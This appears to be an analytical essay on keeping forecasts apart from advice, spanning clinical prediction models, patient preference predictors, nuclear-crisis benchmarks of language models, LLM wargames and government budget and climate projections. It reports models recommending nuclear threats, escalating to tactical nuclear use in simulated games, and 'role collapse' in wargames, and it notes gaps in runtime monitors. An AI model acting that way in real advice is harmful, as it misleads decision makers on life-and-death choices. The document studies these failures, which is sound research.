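If the hospital had sent its asthma patients home, someone would probably have noticed that 50 had died instead of 10. Sometimes, though, the harm makes a model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people in the last stage of cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical center reserves it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. People with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so they no longer get it, even though their tumors respond better to radiotherapy.

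Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind (these numbers are invented too).

| Tumor | Alive at six months with radiotherapy | Alive at six months without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 |

While everyone gets radiotherapy, the model correctly predicts survival of 60% for patients with slow-growing tumors and 40% for those with fast-growing tumors, and its AUC is 0.60. The center then stops treating anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%. Twenty more patients with fast-growing tumors die within six months, while those with slow-growing tumors still get radiotherapy that doesn't improve their survival. Survival now differs more between the groups, so the AUC rises to 0.71, and a manager who looked only at the AUC would think the project had succeeded.

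van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. There is one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome, and a single feature divides the patients into two groups. Before the model, doctors treated everybody or nobody. Afterward, they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome exceeds a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and neither group's outcome is certain.

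If the outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment never makes it less likely, the AUC stays the same or rises. If doctors used to treat everyone and the treatment helped the group that no longer gets it, the model also does harm. Both results hold however accurate the model was on past patients. Real hospitals rarely treat everybody or nobody, so the theorem doesn't show how often such harm occurs. In the researchers' simulations, harm arose without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

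A helpful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose doctors have been treating nobody, and without treatment 30 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people would have a heart attack. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors give them a drug, and only 10 of them have a heart attack. The drug has prevented 20 heart attacks, but the model's AUC has fallen from 0.66 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

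Checking calibration helps more, because it exposes the radiotherapy model, which still predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors will survive when only 20% do. But the heart attack model is now miscalibrated too, because it helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, which makes it useless for decisions. A loss of calibration therefore shows that something has changed, but not whether patients are better off.

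The usual response to such a loss is to retrain the model on recent patients. The radiotherapy model would then correctly predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumors, and doctors would have more reason to withhold the treatment that could raise it to 40%.

### Predicting outcomes under each treatment

A better model would give a conditional forecast for each option. For a fast-growing tumor, it would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without, and for a slow-growing one, 60% either way. The center could then see which patients to treat.

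Adding the treatment to the model's inputs isn't enough, because doctors choose whom to treat. In this invented record, doctors gave a drug mostly to severely ill patients.

| Illness | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 of 20 died (10%) | 12 of 80 died (15%) |
| Severe | 32 of 80 died (40%) | 10 of 20 died (50%) |
| All patients | 34 of 100 died (34%) | 22 of 100 died (22%) |

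Overall, the drug seems to raise the death rate from 22% to 34%, yet fewer patients died with it in both groups. To estimate what would happen if everybody took treatment t, an analyst averages over the severity s of the illness:

P(death | do(t)) = Σ P(death | t, s) · P(s)

Half of the patients are severely ill, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 25% with the drug and 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 32.5% without it.

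This calculation needs three assumptions. *Exchangeability* means that patients with the same recorded facts would have had the same risks on average, whichever treatment they received. It fails if the record leaves out a confounder, such as how frail a patient looked. *Positivity* means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. If all severely ill patients had taken the drug, there would be no data for the 50% in the table. The asthma data nearly violate positivity, since hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma. The treatment also has to be clearly defined, because prescribing a daily drug and taking it every day can have quite different results.

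These requirements also apply to generative models. A user of Epic's model could insert a different drug into a patient's record and compare the simulated futures. According to *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), if exchangeability or positivity fails, this procedure reproduces past patterns of treatment selection instead of showing what the treatment would do. A strong diabetes drug might look harmful because doctors give it to people whose diabetes is already severe. Nagarathnam and colleagues tested predictions of blood sugar and cholesterol after a change of medication, and they warn that such predictions are not estimates of the change's causal effect. Waxler and colleagues left questions such as "What if metformin were initiated today?" to future work.

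Two recent studies show how hard it is to check such answers. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a model on simulated patients with high blood pressure. Researchers ran the simulation from the same starting point with and without blood pressure drugs, so they knew that the drugs lowered pressure by 20.48 points. The model's estimates were off by 0.07 to 2.07 points on average. That is a good result, but doctors decide who gets the drug in real records, and the simulation removed this main difficulty.

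Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, used a model trained on data from more than 300,000 real patients. When they changed the data of COVID-19 patients to make them older, or to give them worse results on two blood tests, the model simulated more deaths. It had evidently learned which patients are at risk. But doctors can't change a patient's age, so this test gives little reason to trust the model about treatments.

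A randomized trial makes the groups exchangeable by letting chance decide who gets the treatment, so they are alike on average even in ways that nobody recorded. Trials seldom include enough people to estimate the effect for every kind of patient, so doctors often combine a trial's average result with a prediction of the patient's untreated risk. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, it lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by 1. This calculation assumes that the drug reduces risk by the same proportion in both patients, an assumption that would fail for the radiotherapy patients.

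Hospitals can also run a trial of the model itself, by showing its predictions to some randomly chosen wards and comparing patients' health there with patients' health in the other wards. Such a trial would have revealed the 20 extra deaths in the radiotherapy example. Some questions can't be tested in a trial because it would be unethical, such as one that sent people with asthma and pneumonia home at random. The system should then report that it has no estimate and leave the judgment to doctors who understand the disease.

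### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

A forecast of a patient's choice can properly guide a decision when she cannot make it herself, for example because she is in a coma. A relative or another *surrogate* then usually decides for her. In many countries, the surrogate must use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what she would have decided and an ethical claim that following her decision is right. The ethical claim makes the forecast relevant to the decision. What most people would choose is at best evidence of what she would have chosen.

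Surrogates often have to guess what a patient would want. Most people leave no written instructions, and the instructions that do exist often don't cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* Researchers have tested surrogates' accuracy by asking patients what they would want in imagined situations, then asking their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in which surrogates were wrong about a third of the time.

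In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Rid and Wendler had no results from a working tool, but they thought existing evidence suggested the predictor would be at least as accurate as surrogates for an average person.

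The case for a predictor is stronger when the surrogate barely knows the patient. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* reports that estranged relatives and court-appointed surrogates often do no better than chance. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that surrogates find these decisions very stressful, and that the patient's values matter most when no treatment is medically best.

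Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare a predictor with a surrogate, because the two kinds of error have such different consequences. Suppose that, of 100 patients who can't breathe unaided after a severe stroke, 70 would refuse a ventilator and 30 would want one. A predictor that always predicts refusal is right for 70 patients, but all 30 who wanted a ventilator die. Surrogates who are right two-thirds of the time in each group are right for only about 67 patients, but 10 patients die against their wishes instead of 30, and about 23 are kept alive against theirs.

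The decision therefore requires judging the relative harm of the errors as well as estimating a probability. If letting someone die against her wishes is three times as bad as ventilating her against them, doctors should withhold the ventilator only if the chance that she would refuse it is above 75%, so a 70% forecast would not be enough. The predictor should report the probability and let people set the threshold.

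Critics object that predicting a patient's wishes from other people's answers ignores her own reasons, and they worry about fairness and trust. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a predictor that uses a language model and information about the individual patient. This could help if she had written or talked about such decisions. But normative bias could distort the model's predictions, and nobody can check a prediction about a patient who never recovers the ability to decide.

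Rid and Wendler proposed to collect the predictor's training data by asking people what they want. A predictor trained on hospital records would instead predict what care similar patients received. If doctors had offered a minority group less intensive care, that pattern could appear in the predictions as a preference for less intensive care.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, some of whom feared that predictors might be biased against minorities or used to deny expensive care. Twenty-one supported the idea of using a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should decide how treatment decisions are made. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen, and even a perfectly accurate predictor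 estimates only the latter.

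## Military and foreign-policy advice

Governments assigned forecasting and advising to different people long before software could do either. In the United States, intelligence analysts estimate what other countries will do, and political leaders and their staffs decide how to respond. Language models now help with both jobs, and a loosely worded prompt can lead a model to mix forecasts with advice.

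### Analysts who estimate and officials who decide

US law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, to put someone in charge of keeping finished intelligence objective and independent of politics. The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203. They date from 2007 and were last approved in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. ODNI's *ICD 203* forbids analysts to shape an assessment for "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint" and requires methods that reveal analysts' biases. By convention, an analyst may write that a rival will probably escalate but leaves it to others to recommend that the president offer a deal.

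Separating forecasts from advice protects the forecasts from analysts' policy preferences. If analysts also gave advice, those who wanted the government to hold firm would be tempted to overstate the chance that a rival would back down, and leaders would have no independent estimate to check theirs against.

Americans have argued since the 1940s about how far apart intelligence analysts and policymakers should be. Sherman Kent set out the classic position in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), which Davis, in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, calls probably the most influential book on US intelligence analysis. Kent thought analysts needed enough contact with policymakers to know which questions mattered, but would lose their objectivity if they had too much. The political scientist Willmoore Kendall objected that Kent treated the future as a tape already printed inside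 a machine, which analysts read out to the planners, when planners want to know how they can change what happens.

Kendall was right about overall estimates. A figure such as the 48% chance of escalation in the dispute between two governments doesn't show leaders how to lower the risk. Analysts can show them with conditional forecasts, which estimate the risk under each option. A ban on advocacy doesn't prevent this, because analysts can make these forecasts without recommending an option.

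Part of the dispute remains because someone has to choose which options to analyze. Analysts serve the leaders' agenda if they study only the options leaders favor, but they take some part in making policy if they add their own. A reasonable compromise is for analysts to add options and estimate their results, and for others to rank them. Software can do the same by keeping the forecaster separate from the adviser.

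### The enemy's most likely and most dangerous moves

In a related custom, military intelligence staff describe several courses of action open to the enemy and usually single out the *most likely* and the *most dangerous*. The most likely course is a forecast of behavior, while the most dangerous is the one that would do the most harm, given what the commander wants to protect. The most dangerous course may be very improbable.

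The two labels are not enough to choose a plan. In this invented example, a commander has one reserve force and three places to put it. The figures are expected casualties.

| Position of the reserve | Enemy attacks by road (50%) | Enemy crosses the river (40%) | Enemy lands at the airfield (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 60 | 100 | 39 |
| River | 30 | 10 | 100 | 29 |
| Airfield | 30 | 60 | 20 | 41 |

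The road attack is the most likely move and the landing is the most dangerous, but the reserve belongs at the river. A commander who heard only about the road attack and the landing would probably not put it there. The table assumes that the enemy can't see the reserve. If the enemy can see it, they will adapt, so each row needs its own probabilities.

The question "What is the biggest threat?" mixes how likely an enemy move is with how much harm it would do. A planner who uses a language model should therefore ask for the probability of every enemy move under each of the commander's options, and ask about the harm from each move separately.

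### What eight models recommended in nuclear crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest test of language models as nuclear advisers. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate a crisis. The other 75 are divided equally among arms control, stopping another state's nuclear program, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons.

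The scenarios have blanks for the names of the states. The researchers filled in different countries and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences that put more pressure on the decision maker. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options reshuffled each time, which gave 380,560 responses.

The instructions described the model as an adviser "tasked with producing a recommended action". In one scenario, China has used conventional weapons to destroy half of the US nuclear arsenal, and the model is asked how the United States should proceed. It could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The main measure was the share of answers in which the model chose either nuclear option.

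That share ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The name of the client state made a large difference to how often the models chose nuclear options. Averaged over the models, the share was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest. France ranked level with Russia, and China just below the United Kingdom, so the ranking didn't divide Western states from the rest. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan.

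The added sentences had less effect. One version of the prompts described the situation as a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This changed the models' rates by between −1.3 and +8.3 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three models. A version that mentioned a smaller, tactical strike had a statistically significant effect only on DeepSeek (+5.4 percentage points).

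The models often disagreed with themselves when they received the same escalation prompt again.

| Model | Prompts with five identical answers | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
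| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Some variation could be harmless in a forecast. A forecaster who thinks a nuclear threat is 20% likely might predict it in one run out of five, although stating the probability would be much clearer. An adviser who recommends a nuclear threat in one of five runs on the same facts has given bad advice at least once, unless the options are about equally good. A client who asks only once can't see that the advice varies. Consistency doesn't prove that advice is good, either. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

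A model's answers in the escalation scenarios poorly predicted its answers on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in those scenarios, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. At least 99% of every model's answers opposed building nuclear weapons. The results on stopping another state's program need some care because, in the paper's worked example, the option labeled "no intervention" describes a military operation and the one labeled "high intervention" describes doing nothing.

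The fixed list of options also left out advice that the models would otherwise have given. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" and asked the models to describe an alternative. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 arms control alternatives were forms of conditional cooperation, which the original choice between "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" had excluded.

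The benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether 31% is too high. It also covers only particular versions of the models and prompts in English. Jensen and colleagues cite another study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The advice shouldn't depend on the language of the reasoning, because the client's position is the same in either language.

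### Advice for North Korea or a forecast of North Korea

One explanation for the difference between the advice for North Korea and the advice for the United States is that each suits the country's situation. North Korea has weaker conventional forces, so a conventional threat may achieve less for it and a nuclear threat more. Another is that the models presented a forecast as advice. News reports and histories describe many North Korean nuclear threats, and a model that has learned what North Korea tends to do could recommend the same thing when someone asks what North Korea should do.

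The second explanation is an inference from the benchmark's design, not one of its findings. Jensen and colleagues mention training data as a possible cause of the differences but say that their design can't establish causes. They also warn against calling the differences a bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advising it to make a threat may be appropriate. They say the country results are not claims about "how those states behave or should behave". They prompted only for recommendations, so there are no forecasts to compare the recommendations with.

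The models' reasons don't show whether they were giving advice or predicting what the state would do. They often referred to the state's own doctrine, and 25% of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. That policy is a sound reason for advice if breaking a public promise would lose China trust, or if its rivals have planned around the promise. But it is also the obvious basis for predicting what China will do. An adviser that only restates the policy doesn't help a Chinese leader judge whether it still serves the country.

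The prompts also don't state the client's aims. A model asked how North Korea should proceed has to assume whether the government cares most about its own survival, its territory or the lives of its people. Different assumptions for different states could produce different advice, even if the model used no forecast of what each state would do.

The scenarios about building nuclear weapons provide weak evidence against the forecast explanation. The models almost never recommended that any client build a weapon, although the possible clients included Iraq, Libya and South Africa, which all once had weapons programs. If the models had been predicting from each state's history, they would probably have recommended building one more often. However, these states have since given up their programs, and the prompts included an official's opinion, such as a concern about violating a treaty, that could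 affect the answer.

Paired questions would give much better evidence. A tester could take each escalation scenario and ask about it three times, in separate conversations:

1. **Forecast.** "What will North Korea do? Give a probability for each of the five options, whether or not it would be wise."
2. **Conditional forecasts.** "For each option, how likely is the other state to back down, hold its position or escalate if North Korea takes it?"
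3. **Advice.** "North Korea wants, in this order, to avoid a nuclear war, to keep its government in power and to keep its territory. Which option should it take?"

The tester would then put the same questions about the United States, with the same aims, and compare the answers.

| Does the forecast differ between the states? | Do the conditional forecasts differ? | Does the advice differ? | Likely reading |
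|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The model keeps the forecast out of its advice. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model is probably using the forecast as advice. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The advice may fit the state. |

In the second row, the model forecasts that each option would work equally well for both states and has information that their aims are the same, so its analysis does not justify advising them differently. In the third row, the tester can use the conditional forecasts to calculate which option best serves the aims, then check whether the model recommended it. Swap tests, which change one input at a time, would still give firmer evidence of what caused the difference in advice.

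The forecasts would also have faults, since normative bias could make a post-trained model underestimate how often any state makes threats. But the tester only needs to know whether the model's advice follows its forecasts, even if those forecasts are wrong. The study would be fairly small. The benchmark has 1,972 escalation prompts without added sentences, so asking eight models one more question five times per prompt would take 78,880 responses, about a fifth of the original number.

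### Models that play national leaders

Other researchers have had models act as the government instead of advising it. The worry about escalation goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which reported that most models escalated in simulated conflicts between invented nations, in rare cases to using nuclear weapons.

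Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next action and stated its confidence. Finally, it chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ, and explained any mismatch between its action and its forecast. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the model saw them as descriptions without numbers.

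Unlike the nuclear benchmark, this procedure separates the forecast from the choice. A single forecast is enough for the current turn because both sides move at the same time and can't react to each other's choices. Later turns need conditional forecasts because the opponent will respond to what it has just seen.

No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, and threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, according to League and Dawson's account of the study. Some of the escalation came from accidents built into the simulation, which occasionally replaced a model's action with a more violent one.

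Deadlines seemed to change how the models played. Claude won all of its open-ended games against the other two models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. The samples are small, though, with Claude playing only six games of each kind.

The study is evidence of how these three models behave when they play leaders under these rules, but not direct evidence of what they would advise. A model told to play a leader may do what it predicts such a leader would do, and Payne's background material described one of the two leaders as tolerant of risk. The games also don't forecast what human leaders would do. Payne thinks such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. In an essay for the online magazine War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda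 and Andrew Reddie describe wargame data as fundamentally human, because players bring their professional beliefs and tolerance for risk to the game. They think games between models reveal much more about the models than about people.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They had models play Red and Blue, nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. At first the models set their own goals and described their moves freely, and they avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. The game turned nuclear only when the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

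League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. Panda and Reddie blame the training texts, which they think contain far more about coercion than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson admit that their three cases, with a few runs each, aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Unlike Payne's game, theirs let players make moves freely instead of picking from a menu, and let them choose their own goals. They don't know which change mattered, but their runs do show that models don't escalate under every set of rules.

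Changing the objective can change the advice without changing any forecast. In the dispute between two governments, offering a deal is worth 2.9 and holding firm is worth −8. Suppose the government being advised says that only a settlement on its own terms counts, so the rival's backing down is still worth 10 and every other result is worth 0. With the chance of the rival backing down still at 0.4, holding firm is now worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 and offering a deal is worth 0. An adviser that recommends holding firm has followed its instructions correctly, but the instructions left out the harm a war would do. An objective for such a system should include what the client is afraid of losing.

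League and Dawson propose an experiment to help separate the explanations. It would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario, and vary whether the players choose from a menu and whether the game sets their goals. They estimate it needs a few hundred runs. If escalation appears only when the game sets the goals, the earlier studies mostly measured the effects of their own rules.

### Wargames as evidence for a plan

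A *wargame* is a simulated conflict in which the players' decisions affect what happens next. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes games for entertainment from the serious ones that experts use to explore the consequences of strategic decisions. In an open-ended game, players may attempt anything they can describe, and an umpire decides what happens. A language model can act as a player or as the umpire.

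Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that this use is safe. The paper lists five ways such games can fail, among them "role collapse" and "decision laundering". It mainly warns that a model's language determines both what a player attempts and what actually happens in the game.

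Role collapse can occur when the same model plays Red and also acts as umpire. As Red, it might mass troops at the border because it predicts that Blue will back down. As umpire, it then writes that Blue backs down, based on the same prediction. The game seems to confirm Red's forecast, but the same assumption produced both the move and the outcome. A real opponent, or a separate umpire with different assumptions, might have exposed that assumption.

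Decision laundering plausibly means giving a decision authority by running it through a wargame. A staff that already favors a plan might run it 100 times, find that it succeeds in 80 and report that "the wargame supports the plan". Leaders would take this as a forecast, when it actually combines the staff's preference with the model's assumptions. More runs wouldn't help. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

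Matlin thinks these games should be used today to stress-test models that influence decisions. On that view, a game is informative when the model escalates, because this exposes a fault, but the planner learns little when the plan succeeds.

A model can help more modestly by playing the adversary against human players. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* describes an exercise in which an off-the-shelf AI system played Russia against NATO defense attachés in an imagined Arctic crisis. The AI combined economic pressure, ambiguity and deniable operations into a coherent strategy that challenged the attachés realistically. It was weaker at portraying the psychology of leaders, friction between institutions and the volatile decisions that NSI considers typical of Russia in a crisis. These factors can make a state depart from a sensible plan, so a forecaster who relied on the AI player could mistake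 what Russia should do for what it would do. The exercise tested whether experts found the behavior realistic, which is a fair standard for training officers but not enough for forecasting, because experts can find a move realistic that Russia would never make.

Such forecasts are hard to check against past wars because the models' training data includes how those wars ended. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) identify this as a major obstacle to judging whether a model can reason about a war in advance, in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*. League and Dawson saw an extreme case in a set of Napoleonic games, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened in the game. A system that repeats history in this way is neither forecasting nor giving advice about the situation it was given.

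### What governments are known to use

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such promises still allow models to influence the estimates and options that the humans see.

The best-documented military planning system is Thunderforge, a US Department of Defense program. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, 2026) reports that Thunderforge uses language-model agents to develop campaigns, generate courses of action, run wargames and allocate resources, and that its first users include two combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or field. Some of these tasks call for forecasts and others for advice. Generating courses of action could mean forecasting what the enemy will do or advising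 the commander on what to do.

Jensen and colleagues also cite a March 2026 *Washington Post* report that called Anthropic's Claude "central" to the US campaign in Iran, and the Pentagon's December 2025 announcement of GenAI.mil, a generative AI platform. These accounts show that the military uses language models, but not how its staff word their questions or whether the interfaces label forecasts and advice.

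The CIA has been more open about an experiment described in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in which intelligence officers try out AI assistants in unclassified wargames that simulate their future work. The games run on Snow Globe, a prototype that can use any developer's language model. Such games would be a good way to test whether officers confuse forecasts with recommendations, since mistakes in a game do no harm.

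Kekatos proposes separate monitors for agents that can act as well as advise. The monitors check each proposed action against written policy, taking into account where the agent is, what it has already done and what its message says. They block any violation and record the reason. In simulated missions, they prevented the violations that had occurred in most missions without them. But such monitors can catch only what a rule forbids, so they would not block a recommendation based on what other commanders usually do.

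Independent tests are scarce. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts of papers on AI and its governance published from 2018 to April 2026. They found 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign-policy work. The count matters more than the percentage, because most AI papers have nothing to do with diplomacy. The count could be too low. They checked 500 of the records that their search terms had excluded and found no misses, but even if those records were a random sample, the miss rate could still be up to about 0.6%, or several hundred papers.

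They attribute the gap to secrecy and to the difficulty of testing. Governments hide from their rivals how they use AI, and suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons to keep quiet about failures, so the most consequential systems are the least visible. Testing is hard because states conceal or misrepresent what they want, nobody can observe what would have happened under another policy, and a government may pursue security, trade and its own reelection at once.

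Those difficulties are greater for advice than for forecasts, because officials may disagree about the aims the advice should serve. Pozniak and Sania recommend breaking foreign-policy work into limited tasks that evaluators can test separately, with people combining the results. A foreign ministry could start by scoring a system's forecasts of what other governments will do, and could have experts review the system's recommendations for unstated aims and missing options.

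Advice from AI may also become useful for forecasting. League and Dawson point out that a state may be able to predict its adversaries' decisions better if it knows which models they consult. If a rival usually follows its model's recommendations, an analyst can ask the same model to advise the rival and use the answer as evidence of what the rival will do. This avoids the error of using an ideal as a forecast, provided the analyst has evidence that the rival listens to the model. The analyst would also have to ask many times, because the models in the nuclear benchmark seldom gave five identical answers, and would still have to guess the rival's prompt.

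## Advice to governments on domestic policy

The size of the national debt in ten years depends partly on what the government itself does, since it can change its tax laws at any time. Many public bodies therefore publish a *projection*, which estimates what would happen under a stated policy without predicting or recommending that policy.

### The CBO baseline

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the costs of laws for the US Congress. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the agency makes no policy recommendations and doesn't try to predict how Congress might change existing laws. Its *baseline* shows what would happen to spending, revenue and debt over ten years if current laws generally stayed in place. CBO compares proposed laws with this baseline and publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year.

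The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecasts how people outside Congress would respond to a law, but not what Congress will enact, since that is its client's own choice. Its estimate for a farm bill accounts for changes in crop production, and its estimate for a benefit accounts for how many people will claim it.

Another edition of CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* states that the baseline projections "are not predictions of budgetary or economic outcomes", though they are easy to read as forecasts. In its latest baseline, CBO (2026) projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what the economy produces in a year) in 2026 to 120% in 2036. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, or CRFB (2026), put the 2036 figure at 131% if the Supreme Court struck down many recent tariffs, Congress made the temporary parts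 of its 2025 budget law permanent, and enhanced health insurance subsidies returned. CRFB's figure is also a projection, because it assumes a set of policies. A forecast would need a probability for each set. If these two sets were the only possibilities and equally likely, expected debt in 2036 would be 125.5% of GDP.

The baseline also departs from current law in places. Congress requires CBO to assume that most large expiring programs and certain expiring taxes will continue, and that Social Security will pay full benefits even after its retirement fund runs out, which CBO expects in 2033. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) attributes $3.1 trillion of the deficits projected for 2026 to 2035 to these assumptions. Under current law, retirement benefits would fall by about a quarter when the fund runs out. Congress would probably prevent that cut, so assuming full benefits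 makes the baseline a better forecast but a less accurate description of the law. CBO publishes the size of each departure, so readers can remove it from the baseline.

The White House budget office (OMB) has its own baseline, which its *Current Services Estimates* describes as neither a prediction of the final budget nor a proposed budget. But the baseline uses the economic assumptions the White House expects to hold if Congress enacts the president's proposals. If those proposals would raise growth, the baseline will show a smaller deficit than there would really be without new policies. OMB says that using one set of assumptions makes it easier to isolate the effect of each proposal. A ministry that buys software to project results "without reform" should check whether the software's growth rate depends on the reform.

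### The IPCC's rule

No single government's laws determine the world's emissions, so the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, can't rely on a baseline like CBO's. The IPCC (1998) adopted the principle that its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", though they may deal objectively with facts relevant to particular policies. The IPCC (2010) later described its goal as providing information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

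Climate simulations often estimate how much the world will probably warm if emissions follow a certain path. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, explains that researchers have long called these simulations "projections" because human choices are hard to predict. Its examples from the past 40 years include fracking, cheaper renewable energy, and climate policies that governments adopted and then reversed. Early scenarios could assume no climate policy, but governments have since acted, so it is no longer obvious what "business as usual" means.

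The IPCC's rule still allows practical help. In September 2023, about 170 policymakers, practitioners and IPCC authors met in London to discuss how to make the reports more useful, and participants repeatedly asked for assessments of what had worked and why. *AR7 Idea Generation Workshop* (De Meyer, Steller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "actionable" information, which helps someone understand how to act, from prescriptive advice, which tells someone what they should do. For example, explaining why a flood barrier worked in certain cities is actionable, while telling a government to build one is prescriptive.

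Staying neutral is harder when choosing what to show, because an adviser who recommends nothing can still influence governments by choosing which options they see. For its 2001 report, the IPCC drew a diagram that used color to show how risks grow as the world warms. A US government reviewer thought it came too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought it understated how early dangerous effects might begin. Later, many scenarios met temperature targets by assuming heavy use of a largely unproven technology that burns plants for energy and stores the carbon dioxide. Critics said this made the targets look achievable without faster cuts in emissions. The technology has since appeared in national plans, although the IPCC never told governments to use it.

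### Central banks that forecast their own decisions

Some central banks publish the interest rates they expect to set over the next few years. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, explains in *What is the policy rate forecast?* that its rate path shows what its board considers "a well-balanced monetary policy". That makes the path a plan, or advice that the board gives itself. The bank also calls it a forecast and describes it as "an assessment – not a promise".

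A central bank can defensibly publish a single interest rate path as both a forecast and a recommendation. Its board sets the rate, so the board's view of the right rate is good evidence of what it will do. Households and firms also act on the published path, so publishing it is part of the policy. Neither reason usually applies to an outside adviser.

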